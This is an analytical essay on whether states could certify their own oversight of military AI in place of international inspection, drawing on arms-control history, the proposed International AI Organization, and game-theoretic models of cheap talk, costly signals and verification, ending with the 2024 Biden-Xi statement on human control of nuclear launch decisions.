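# Certified National Oversight of Military AI as a Substitute for International Inspection

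## The proposal and the inspection it would replace

Certified national oversight is one way an international agreement could deal with military artificial intelligence. Each state would keep its military and intelligence AI under its own rules and regularly send an international body a certificate, a formal statement that the rules exist and that its forces follow them. The certificate would replace inspection, meaning an examination of sites, systems or records by people who do not answer to the inspected state. No international body yet certifies the oversight of military AI, so most of the evidence on how well this could work comes from older experience with arms registers, military information exchanges and disarmament treaties.

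In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry files a certificate of a few pages every January. The ministry lists its rules on AI in weapons, targeting and intelligence analysis, names the office that applies them, and declares over the minister's signature that every system fielded in the past year went through testing and legal review. A clerk at the international body logs the certificate and sends copies to the other members. No inspector enters a military site and nobody abroad sees a test result, so an analyst in a rival capital has to decide how far to trust the certificate without that evidence.

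In arms control, the list of rules and offices is called a declaration, a state's report of facts about itself. The analyst's job is verification, the process of judging whether a state keeps a commitment. Means of verification include inspection and what diplomats call national technical means, which are a government's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence collection. A certificate that nobody checks is closest to a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding between states without limiting their forces. Such measures are usually voluntary or only politically binding.

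Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the legal review that the minister mentions. Each party must determine whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon. The state does this itself and has no duty to show anyone the result. GC REAIM is a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) treats such reviews as valuable but possibly insufficient on their own, because private companies now develop so much of the technology.

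### Four arrangements

States that keep their military AI under national rules can differ in how much they tell other states about those rules. The table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What the ministry sends abroad | Who checks that the forces keep the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | The state, if anyone |
| Reporting of rules | The text of its rules and the names of the offices that apply them | The state, if anyone |
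| Self-certification | The rules, and a signed statement that its forces keep them | The state alone |
| Certification checked by outsiders | The same statement, with access to enough material to test it | People who do not answer to the state |

Under reporting alone, a rival can study the ministry's text and may learn from changes to it the following year, but the ministry makes no claim about what its forces do. Self-certification adds that claim. If the ministry lies, a rival with good intelligence can catch it, which is a small gain over having no claim to check.

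Only reporting and self-certification are strictly substitutes for inspection. Full exemption replaces inspection with nothing, and certification checked by outsiders keeps the inspectors but changes what they examine. They might read the ministry's review files and question the officials who signed them, without ever seeing a weapon. This is much less intrusive than examining the weapon's software. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes what the more intrusive kind of inspection might involve, with third parties establishing whether a system contains any AI and whether that AI could control functions an agreement regulates. It is far from clear whether a government that bars inspectors from its bases would let them read its review files.

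### The International AI Organization

There is a detailed civilian model for certifying a government's oversight of AI and leaving the technology itself to that government. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify state jurisdictions rather than firms or individual AI projects.

States first agree on minimum standards for the most capable AI models. Each state then writes the standards into its own law, and a national regulator licenses models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic), the firms that train them, and data centres above a certain size (for example, 1,000 specialised chips). The IAIO examines the regulator to determine whether the state has adopted the standards and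 can reliably enforce them, then grants or refuses the certificate. Trager and colleagues borrowed this design from the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, all of which assess how well states supervise activity under their own jurisdiction.

Member states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold advanced chips from those jurisdictions. In a stronger version, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate, so they apply by default and exempting an outsider takes political effort.

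Much of the plan's appeal is that it would keep company secrets from the IAIO. Inspectors with enough access to test the most advanced models would probably learn how to build them, and could take that knowledge to other countries. Military leaders worried about their own secrets would recognize this concern. Under the plan, domestic regulators deal with the firms and act as a "firewall" between company secrets and the international staff, although a state that can't afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly.

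The plan leaves out armed forces. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, such as those of the military or the intelligence services. This definition depends on who built a system, but elsewhere the same work bases the distinction on what the system is for. A commercial model bought by a defence ministry is civilian by origin but military by use, so anyone drafting a certificate would have to decide which test applies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites US government awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as evidence of military interest in such purchases.

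Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first mostly for reasons of order and timing. Private firms led the field, investing about $47 billion in AI in the United States in 2022, compared with roughly $3 billion from the federal government. Civilian regulation also looked feasible, since every leading AI state was already debating domestic rules. Arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want it to delay civilian regulation. They did not consider military AI less dangerous. They wrote that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities and compete more fiercely than firms do, so work on military AI should go on in parallel.

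They also hoped that civilian standards might become the yardstick for military systems, and civilian procedures a "testing ground" for military ones. Harack's (2024) slides on the same plan, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, list "Laying the groundwork for governing military AI" among its advantages.

### From civilian to military certification

Extending certification to armed forces would therefore go beyond what Trager and colleagues propose. The ministry that files every January departs from their plan both by including military AI and by issuing its own certificate. Under the IAIO plan, outsiders examine the state's oversight before granting the certificate, which puts the plan in the bottom row of the table. The trade sanction is also weaker for military AI, because a targeting model that an army builds for itself does not pass through customs.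 The credibility of the civilian scheme does not automatically extend to a military scheme of this kind.

A published proposal for exactly this extension is hard to find, but related work proposes parts of it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for "a voluntary international consortium" in which states define and refine oversight standards for AI-based lethal autonomous weapons, through a standing forum rather than a fixed treaty. States could certify themselves against standards like those. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, consider it useful, "indeed necessary", for each state to designate a body that coordinates oversight of military AI and implements international principles and national strategy. That body would be the obvious one to prepare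 the certificate. The GC REAIM commissioners recommend national policies that are "demonstrably grounded" in training and rigorous testing, alongside a permanent international dialogue, but do not ask states to submit to inspectors.

Existing AI law belongs in the top row of the table. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires member states to designate national authorities for market surveillance, for the bodies that assess products, and for fundamental rights. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to have an effective oversight mechanism. Afina and Persi Paoli suggest both as possible models for the military domain. But the AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Convention excludes national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect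 their national security interests, provided those activities respect applicable international law. A state can comply fully with both without telling anyone how its army supervises AI, so even a duty only to report the rules would go beyond what either instrument requires.

### Why accept a certificate at all

The simplest argument for certified national oversight is that states may not accept international inspection. An essay on AI governance in the security magazine War on the Rocks observes that states are unwilling to be open about sensitive tools in military and intelligence operations, and hesitate to give up applications with real strategic use. States have also long resisted inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted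 seven. This was not their only disagreement, but the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests. When the superpowers did agree on arms limits in the early 1970s, they relied on national technical means, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The same work calls on-site inspection the "gold standard" but notes that it takes a long time to establish. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had existed for thirteen years before it had its model inspection agreement.

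Who carries out the inspections also matters. Uppsala University (2026) compiled data on past treaties and found that bilateral agreements use inspectors from the other party 95% of the time. For two rivals, the usual alternative to a certificate is therefore inspection by the other side. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution far more often (47.4%, against 4.9% in bilateral ones), and findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political. A defence ministry might find those inspectors easier to accept, though it would still be showing secrets to foreigners.

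Software also makes inspection difficult, because a satellite can count missile silos but cannot see copies of a model, which are only files. According to Patell and Guest, a rival could be sure that a state's AI posed no mortal threat only if it believed that the powerful systems it knew about lacked the dangerous capabilities or inclinations, and that no others existed. Both claims are hard to verify, and the second might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a whole country.

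This argument is somewhat too broad. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware. Large training runs need large data centres, which satellites can photograph. The oversight being certified is harder to verify. Satellite images would show little about whether a commander really reviews each target that a system suggests, or whether the testing office has ever rejected a weapon.

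Finally, some information may be better than none. Patell and Guest write that diplomatic statements give noisy evidence but are "not valueless", since officials who stress the same aims year after year can shift a rival's estimate of their intentions. They also class private assurances as cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice from the sender, and would use diplomacy only alongside measures that require more.

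### The trouble with a seal

The main objection is that an official seal on an unchecked claim may mislead people who would have discounted the same claim without it. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's work to the regular inspection of lifts. If a sign said that the owner of the house had done the inspecting, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility." A state that certifies itself is in the same position as that owner. An international body that receives the state's certificate, stamps it and posts it on a website adds no evidence that the claim is true, but a casual reader could easily think the body had checked it.

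Self-certification serves the usual purpose of verification poorly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines that purpose as making it "difficult to lie without getting caught", and assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion. A signature does not make evasion any harder. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a group of case studies of security agreements, suggests that checking safety practices may require on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. The certificate would therefore replace inspection where a proper check may have to be unusually intrusive.

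Honest states would also have reason to object to certification without inspection. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy think tank cep, argues that Western limits on military AI are strategically defensible only alongside verifiable international commitments. Without them, the side that restrains itself is at a disadvantage and gets little in return. A government that kept every rule it certified would have no way to show that its certificate was more reliable than a rival's false one.

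The strength of the objection depends on what the certificate would replace. An intelligence service with its own satellites and agents will probably not accept a ministry's signature as proof. Parliaments, smaller states and the press have less information and are easier to mislead, and a government under pressure to admit inspectors could use the certificate to persuade them to stop asking. That is a real loss where inspection was attainable. But if the realistic alternative was full exemption, as under the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, the certificate would give other states information they do not have now, so long as the body that circulates it labels it as the ministry's own unchecked account.

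## What a rival can learn from a certificate it cannot check

The analyst in the rival capital already has an opinion of the ministry when the January certificate arrives. The certificate should change that opinion more the less likely a ministry that breaks its own rules would be to send it. If every violator would send it, it is no evidence of compliance.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a certificate should change an analyst's confidence that a state complies with its rules. Let p be the analyst's confidence before any filing, and q the chance that a non-complying state files the same certificate. If complying states always file, the analyst's confidence after the filing should be p / (p + (1 − p)q).

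In a group of 100 imaginary states, 50 comply, so p is 0.5, and all 50 file certificates. If all 50 violators also file (q = 1), 50 of the 100 certificates are true, and the analyst's confidence stays at 0.50. If 35 violators file (q = 0.7), 50 of 85 certificates are true, and confidence rises to 0.59. If only five violators file (q = 0.1), 50 of 55 are true, and confidence rises to 0.91. All the numbers in the ministry's example, here and below, are illustrative. Longer or more solemn wording does not change q, because a violator can copy it.

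### Why violators file too

A certificate that nobody can check is cheap talk, because it also costs nothing to send and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can sometimes be informative, contrary to the common view. In its example, a firm has a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, knows her own ability while the firm does not. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability and the firm will learn nothing.

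Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. The ministry's certificate will usually fail this test, because a violating ministry also wants the rival to believe that it complies. The rival would then show restraint while the ministry kept its forbidden system, so q is close to 1.

States in a crisis have the same problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models a state that can announce what it would fight for before its opponent decides how much to demand. The announcement itself has no direct consequences for the state. If a tough announcement led the opponent to demand less, every state would make one, however weak its resolve, so the opponent makes the same demand whatever it hears.

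Honest states also have trouble being believed. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and Russia did go on to fight. But the German state secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and according to Fearon such warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate. A ministry that follows every rule has much the same problem when it files a certificate, because a rival knows it would have reason to claim compliance even if it had broken the rules.

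This is somewhat too pessimistic for parts of a certificate where the two states' interests overlap. A rival that overrates the reliability of the ministry's drones may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, so the ministry might want to look only a little better than it is. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed situations of this kind. The sender in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and under further assumptions these reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more similar.

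For instance, suppose that the quality of testing runs from 0 to 1, that the rival initially considers every score equally likely, and that the ministry wants the rival's estimate to be as close as possible to 0.1 above the truth. An exact score would be useless, because the ministry would inflate it and the rival would discount it. But two broad grades can work. The ministry reports "weak" if its score is below 0.3 and "adequate" otherwise, and the rival estimates 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "adequate", the average score in each grade. A ministry with a score of 0.2 wants the rival to estimate 0.3. It reports "weak" honestly, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. Once the ministry wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even two grades no longer give it a reason to report honestly.

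Broad grades might therefore be more believable than detailed scores when both states fear accidents. When a state promises to give up a useful weapon, the two states' preferences probably differ too much for even a broad grade to be believable.

A certificate may also contain a promise about next year, and Farrell and Rabin add a second test for promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it when the listener believes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. Such a promise has a better chance in the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits.

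A hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag prefers to hunt it too, so the promise to do so is self-committing. It is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits gains if the other hunts the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the promise is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to bring the hunters together. An unchecked promise therefore has some chance of working between two states that both prefer mutual restraint to cheating, but the analyst is still trying to find out whether the other state has that preference.

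### How much confidence is enough

Suppose the rival must decide whether to match the restraint that the ministry certifies. The rival gains 1 if the certificate is true and both sides hold back, but loses 9 if the certificate is false and only the rival holds back. If the rival assigns probability c to the certificate being true, its expected gain from relying on it is c − 9(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above 0.90.

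With p at 0.5, a certificate fails this reliance test if all violators would file it, or if 70% would. It passes, by about 0.01, if only 10% would. The limit on q, the share of violators that would file, depends heavily on starting trust. A rival that begins at 0.8 can rely on the certificate as long as q is below about 0.44, whereas one that begins at 0.2 needs q below 0.03. A rival that begins above 0.90 would have shown restraint without any certificate. An unchecked certificate is therefore most useful between states that already nearly trust each other, and least useful between the rivals for whom inspection is hardest to arrange.

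The threshold is also lower when less is at stake. If misplaced trust would do only as much harm as well-placed trust would do good, confidence above 0.50 is enough. The same certificate might give a rival good reason to open talks on avoiding accidents but not to cancel a weapon.

### Making a false certificate expensive

Lowering q requires making lying unattractive. In the simplest version, lying is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If secretly breaking the rules is worth 10 and the penalty for exposure is 40, the chance of detection has to reach 0.25 before lying stops being worthwhile. If exposure also wipes out the gain, 0.20 is enough.

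A detection chance that deters this particular violator may still leave the rival's confidence well short of 0.90, because the rival doesn't know how much the ministry would gain. Suppose the rival thinks a violator's gain is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 20. A detection chance of 0.25 then deters only violators with gains below 10. Half of all violators still file, so q is 0.5 and the rival's confidence is 0.67. With the same penalty, the detection chance would have to be about 0.45 to raise the rival's confidence to 0.90.

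A state can also impose costs on itself. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that states could make commitments more credible by tying their own hands, as *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty, usually imposed by a domestic audience, that applies only if the leader breaks the commitment. Sinking costs means spending up front, as when a government mobilizes troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon leaves open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model fails in some real cases.

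Either kind of cost is informative only if a violator would be less willing than a compliant state to bear it. A new testing office that costs the equivalent of 2 would not deter a state that expects to gain 10 by cheating, so an elaborate compliance bureaucracy can leave q unchanged. A law that removes the minister if the certificate proves false is better targeted, since an honest minister expects no penalty. The international body might also impose the penalty, for example by suspending a member caught lying. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) discusses how such bodies might influence states, both by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals.

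Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost and tested all four on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that a country had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat. The table gives the average ratings beside a rough equivalent of each cost for a ministry that files a certificate.

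| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Equivalent for a certificate | Free | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Setting up a testing office | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A law that removes a minister who files falsely | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Salaries for permanent testing staff | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
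| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Test ranges that make later reviews cheaper | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the experiment, threats with low sunk, tied-hands or instalment costs were no more convincing than costless threats. Even high instalment costs did not make a threat clearly more convincing. Only reducible costs helped at both the low and high levels. A ministry should therefore not expect a token cost to make its certificate much more convincing. But the experiment tested threats by imaginary countries, and people may judge assurances differently.

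Costless threats were also more credible than theory would suggest. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the people who read about one found it credible. That supports the worry that the public could read more into an official-looking certificate than it proves.

### Reassurance between rivals

Most research on signals is about threats, where a state wants to look willing to fight, but the ministry wants to look harmless. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concludes that costly signals can make a state look harmless if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

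Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain Kydd's argument as a game in two rounds. Benign players have stag hunt preferences, hostile players have prisoner's dilemma preferences, and neither player knows which kind the other is. If little is at stake in the first round, hostile players also cooperate, hoping to exploit the other side later. If too much is at stake, benign players are afraid to cooperate. Kydd finds that, however low the initial trust, there is a range of stakes between these extremes at which only benign players cooperate. Filing a certificate that a rival cannot check resembles a first round with almost nothing at stake, so we should expect a hostile state to file one too.

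Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play this game for small sums of money. They varied the opening stakes from a fifth to twice those of the final round, and set the starting chance that a player was benign at a third, a half or two thirds. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative opening moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. This share is the same quantity as the analyst's confidence after a filing, so even the highest stakes in the experiment would have left it short of the 0.90 in the ministry's example.

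Distrust also prevented more cooperation than Kydd's model predicts. When the starting chance was a third, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the final round 60–80% of the time, even at the middling stakes where the signal should have worked best. This happened even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for defence ministries, which have more to lose but also intelligence services and years to study each other. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a rival would respond to a good signal as fully as Bayes' rule implies.

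A state can strengthen its own testing office without waiting for its rival to do the same, because it loses little if the rival does not follow, whereas scrapping weapons first would leave it exposed. But a violator can also strengthen its office safely, unless the office has real power to stop weapons from entering service.

### Reputation, courts and leaks

A ministry's reputation can make its certificates informative only if the rival sometimes finds out whether past ones were true. A defender of self-certification could argue that the ministry will file every year and has a reputation to protect, and Fearon accepts that repeated dealings in sufficiently similar situations can make free statements informative. But if the same secrecy protects every certificate, ten that have never been exposed as false give the rival little more evidence than one.

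Repetition helps deter lying when there is some independent chance of exposure each year. A 5% annual chance comes to about 40% over a decade. A penalty of 40 would then deter a lie worth 10 over the whole decade, but not one worth 10 every year. Reputation is also a weak restraint on a government that expects a secret system to give it a decisive advantage, because it may not care much about its credibility afterwards.

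Domestic punishment may be stronger. Political scientists call the punishment leaders face at home for breaking a public commitment an audience cost, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used survey experiments and found that the public punishes leaders who make threats and back down, across a wide range of conditions. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) looked for the same effect in real crises since 1945 and found "hardly any". The two findings are compatible, because people may disapprove of an empty threat described in a survey while leaders in real crises avoid commitments clear enough to be held against them.

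Autocracies can also produce these costs. *Autocratic Audience Costs* identifies three conditions: domestic groups must be able and willing to coordinate against the leader, they must disapprove of backing down, and outsiders must be able to see that punishment is possible. A party elite can meet these conditions as well as an electorate can, and the paper's statistical tests show no significant signaling advantage for democracies over most autocracies. Smetana (2025) notes in *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes* that experiments are scarcer in autocracies than in democracies, and presents a survey experiment from Russia.

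All of these studies concern threats to use force, which are public. A false certificate about a secret weapon is harder to punish because the public will not know that it is false and, if it finds out, may approve of deceiving a rival. Courts and legislatures lower q only if someone outside the ministry can see the classified records, has the power and the motive to act on them, and would treat a lie to foreigners as an offence. A law against false official statements is not enough if prosecutors answer to the same government or judges defer to its claims of secrecy. The law may also not cover a document addressed to an international body.

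An opposition legislator with security clearance, who can force a hearing, is a more credible threat. The rival also has to know that such hearings happen. This is easier in open political systems, where foreigners can read about past investigations, but secrecy around military AI reduces that advantage. In a closed system, a powerful party organ might punish false reports severely without any outsider learning of it. The rival's estimate of q would then stay high even if the true value were low.

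Domestic checks protect a rival better against certificates that are wrong through accident or insubordination than against deception ordered by the national leadership. If a drone unit skips its tests and tells the minister it ran them, the minister has every reason to catch it, and closed political systems may be quite good at this. But the same discipline will help keep the secret if the leadership has decided to deceive the rival.

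A leak can expose a deliberate lie, and leaks are more likely when more people know the secret. If each insider has an independent one in a thousand chance of leaking each year, the yearly chance of a leak is about 2% with 20 insiders and 39% with 500. In the deterrence example, fewer than 300 insiders would be enough to make lying not worth the risk. But if fear of prison or worse cuts each person's chance of leaking to one in ten thousand, the chance of a leak among 500 insiders falls to about 5%.

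Some violations would involve few people, such as a small team disabling a safeguard in software, while others would be obvious to every crew that used the system. When someone leaks evidence of a violation, the rival must also believe it, and the ministry will probably call it a forgery. Leaked documents that the rival can match against its own intelligence are far more damaging than an anonymous accusation.

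### When a state refuses to file

The analyst may also learn something when a state issues no certificate, but how much depends on whether the state could have lied. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Silence in those games can be very damaging, because the state with the best record publishes it, the next best publishes to avoid being grouped with the rest, and eventually only the worst stay silent. The pressure to publish largely disappears when certificates are unchecked, since a state with a bad record can file a false one.

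Complying states may have their own reasons to refuse. Suppose a fifth of them decline to file because they keep all military procedures secret. If only a tenth of violators would risk a false certificate, a refusal lowers the analyst's confidence that the state is complying from 0.50 to 0.18. If 70% would, confidence falls only to 0.40. Refusals by complying states also make a certificate weaker evidence of compliance. If a tenth of violators file, the analyst's confidence after seeing a certificate is 0.89 instead of 0.91, just below what the rival needs to rely on it.

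Farrell and Rabin describe a case in which silence reveals nothing. Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing, and wants the firm to hire her as a manager and let her choose. She prefers to keep quiet whichever job it is, so her "no comment" does not reveal which one she has in mind. A government that has never disclosed any military procedure is in a similar position, and its refusal to file a certificate is weak evidence of a violation. The analyst should take more notice when a state that has filed for several years suddenly stops. General secrecy does not explain the change well, and one possibility is that the ministry could no longer find an official willing to sign.

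## Choosing what to certify: safe practice or restraint

In the January certificate, the ministry can certify that it tests, reviews and supervises its armed drones, or that it has no drones that choose their own targets. Testing, review and supervision are safety practices, measures that make a military AI system reliable and controllable. Going without such drones is restraint, which means giving up a capability or use that would bring an advantage.

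Horowitz and Scharre (2021) make a similar distinction in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. They separate confidence-building measures, such as publishing how an army tests its AI, from arms control, in which states agree not to develop, field or use certain weapons. One of the confidence-building measures they propose, keeping machines out of nuclear launch decisions, counts as restraint in this section because some states would be giving something up.

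A state usually has its own reason to test a drone, because an unreliable one may miss the enemy or hit friendly troops. It seldom has a selfish reason to do without a drone that works, but its rival gains more from that restraint than from testing. The rival suffers fewer accidents if the state actually tests its drones, but still faces them in a war. If the state really has none, the rival can spend less on defending against them and may not need to build its own.

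A country also gains more by lying about restraint than by lying about safe practice. A ministry that lies about testing saves some money and a few months, but ends up with a drone it can't fully rely on. If it instead lies about having no drones, it keeps a weapon that a trusting rival has decided not to match. Horowitz and Scharre see this danger in codes of conduct for military AI, because a country that cuts its own investment is exposed if others cheat. They think democracies should worry most, since their internal procedures make them more likely to comply with agreements they sign.

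Outsiders usually can't see either kind of compliance, but testing produces records that an honest ministry could share. A ministry claiming restraint has to show that something does not exist anywhere. It could not prove this with any number of empty hangars, though one captured drone could disprove it. Software makes the проblem worse, since the same aircraft might fly under remote control and then choose its own targets later that day. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues more generally that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

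Restraint in how a system behaves in the open is an exception. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other states can watch what an autonomous ship does even if they never see its code.

### Why a state wants its weapons to work

Militaries want technologies that work, and Horowitz and Scharre think existing military institutions may be able to manage AI safety with some adaptation. Extra testing has little downside in peacetime. Rivals can therefore believe even a hostile state when it certifies that it tests its drones, although they had probably assumed so already.

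This self-interest weakens when a state is in a hurry. Horowitz and Scharre describe a race in which each country fields poorly tested systems because it expects the others to do so. The pressure is greatest just before and during wars. They suggest competition may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven technologies to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Militaries also accept accidents as routine, even in training, and arguably care less about safety than about falling behind.

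A certificate about peacetime testing is therefore weak evidence of what the ministry will do in a war. The certificate would be more useful if the ministry also stated whether its rules let anyone skip the tests in an emergency, and who can give permission.

Self-interest also fails when the state pays for testing and others get most of the benefit. Suppose that testing whether a naval drone can tell warships from fishing boats costs the ministry 5, and would prevent expected losses of 3 to its own forces and 6 to foreign crews. The test is worth doing overall, but a ministry that counts only its own losses will skip it. Recall is similar, because a drone that has lost its radio link may keep attacking people on the other side after a ceasefire.

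A rival learns most from certificates about tests like these, which the state might not run for its own benefit. A ministry also has the most reason to lie about these tests, so this part of the certificate needs the most evidence.

### When better testing makes a rival less safe

Even a true certificate of good testing can worry a rival, because good testing may persuade commanders to use a drone they would otherwise distrust and not use. Horowitz and Scharre raise a version of this objection about sharing test methods. If the sharing succeeds, adversaries will field more effective AI, and a country has to weigh that danger against the danger of facing unsafe systems.

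Suppose the ministry has 100 drones, each with a 2% chance per year of attacking something it should not, for an expected two unintended attacks a year. Better testing cuts the chance to 0.5%, so a fleet of the same size would cause one every two years. But if these results lead the ministry to expand the fleet to 500, the expected number rises to 2.5 a year, more than before the testing improved. With 300 drones it would be 1.5. The rival would then suffer fewer accidents than it did originally, but would face three times as many drones in a war, and each would probably work better.

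It is unclear how strongly testing encourages deployment. The objection is strongest when doubts about reliability keep a weapon out of service. It is much weaker when a state would deploy the weapon anyway, because the alternative to 300 well-tested drones may then be 300 poorly tested ones. Horowitz and Scharre consider it unreasonable to expect militaries to refrain from adopting AI overall, just as it would be unreasonable to expect them to refrain from adopting computers or electricity.

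The main reply is that both sides lose from accidents. Drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. In such an incident, one side may retaliate for what was only a malfunction. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a similar interest in 1972, when they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to regulate dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. Horowitz and Scharre consider it a promising model for autonomous systems, but note that incidents between US and Chinese ships and aircraft continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014.

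The reply is convincing for accidents but much less so for a deliberate war, in which a rival would rather face drones that fail. A ministry that wants to reassure its rival should therefore certify the tests that mainly prevent unintended attacks, such as whether a drone stays inside a set area, returns on command and leaves civilian traffic alone. Tests of how often it hits its target mostly make it more dangerous. The two kinds of test overlap, because a drone that recognises fishing boats is also better at finding warships, but the choice of tests can still affect how reassuring a certificate is.

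### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The best-known recent pledge of restraint in military AI came from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records in a single sentence that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the newspaper Dawn. In a transcript held by the American Presidency Project, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted making a public declaration until then, while a US national security memorandum had already prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures.

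The leaders affirmed the need for "human control" but did not promise to maintain it or define the term. The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a state could let AI detect an incoming attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. A president who approved a machine's recommendation in those minutes would literally be in control, but that control might have little practical value.

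An even harder case is a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy has killed the national leadership. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly worked partly this way. If a leader switches on such a system during a crisis, a government could argue that a human made the decision in advance. The pledge Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 would explicitly rule out dead hands and any other automatic trigger.

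The pledge is nevertheless more credible than most promises of restraint, because few states want to hand launch decisions to a machine. Horowitz and Scharre judge that a rival's cheating would do relatively little harm, since most states would sign only if they already made launch decisions as the pledge requires. A country that wants human control for its own reasons does not weaken itself by trusting a false pledge. The rival's system could malfunction whether or not anyone believed the pledge, although a government that believed it might prepare less carefully for a malfunction.

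This argument is weaker for a state that fears losing its leaders and its weapons in a surprise attack. Such a state would find an automatic system attractive, and would also be tempted to sign the pledge and cheat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the more confident countries are that they can strike back, the less likely they should be to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI. An analyst judging the pledge should therefore look at how well the other state's nuclear forces could survive an attack. Satellites can reveal much more about that than about the launch procedure.

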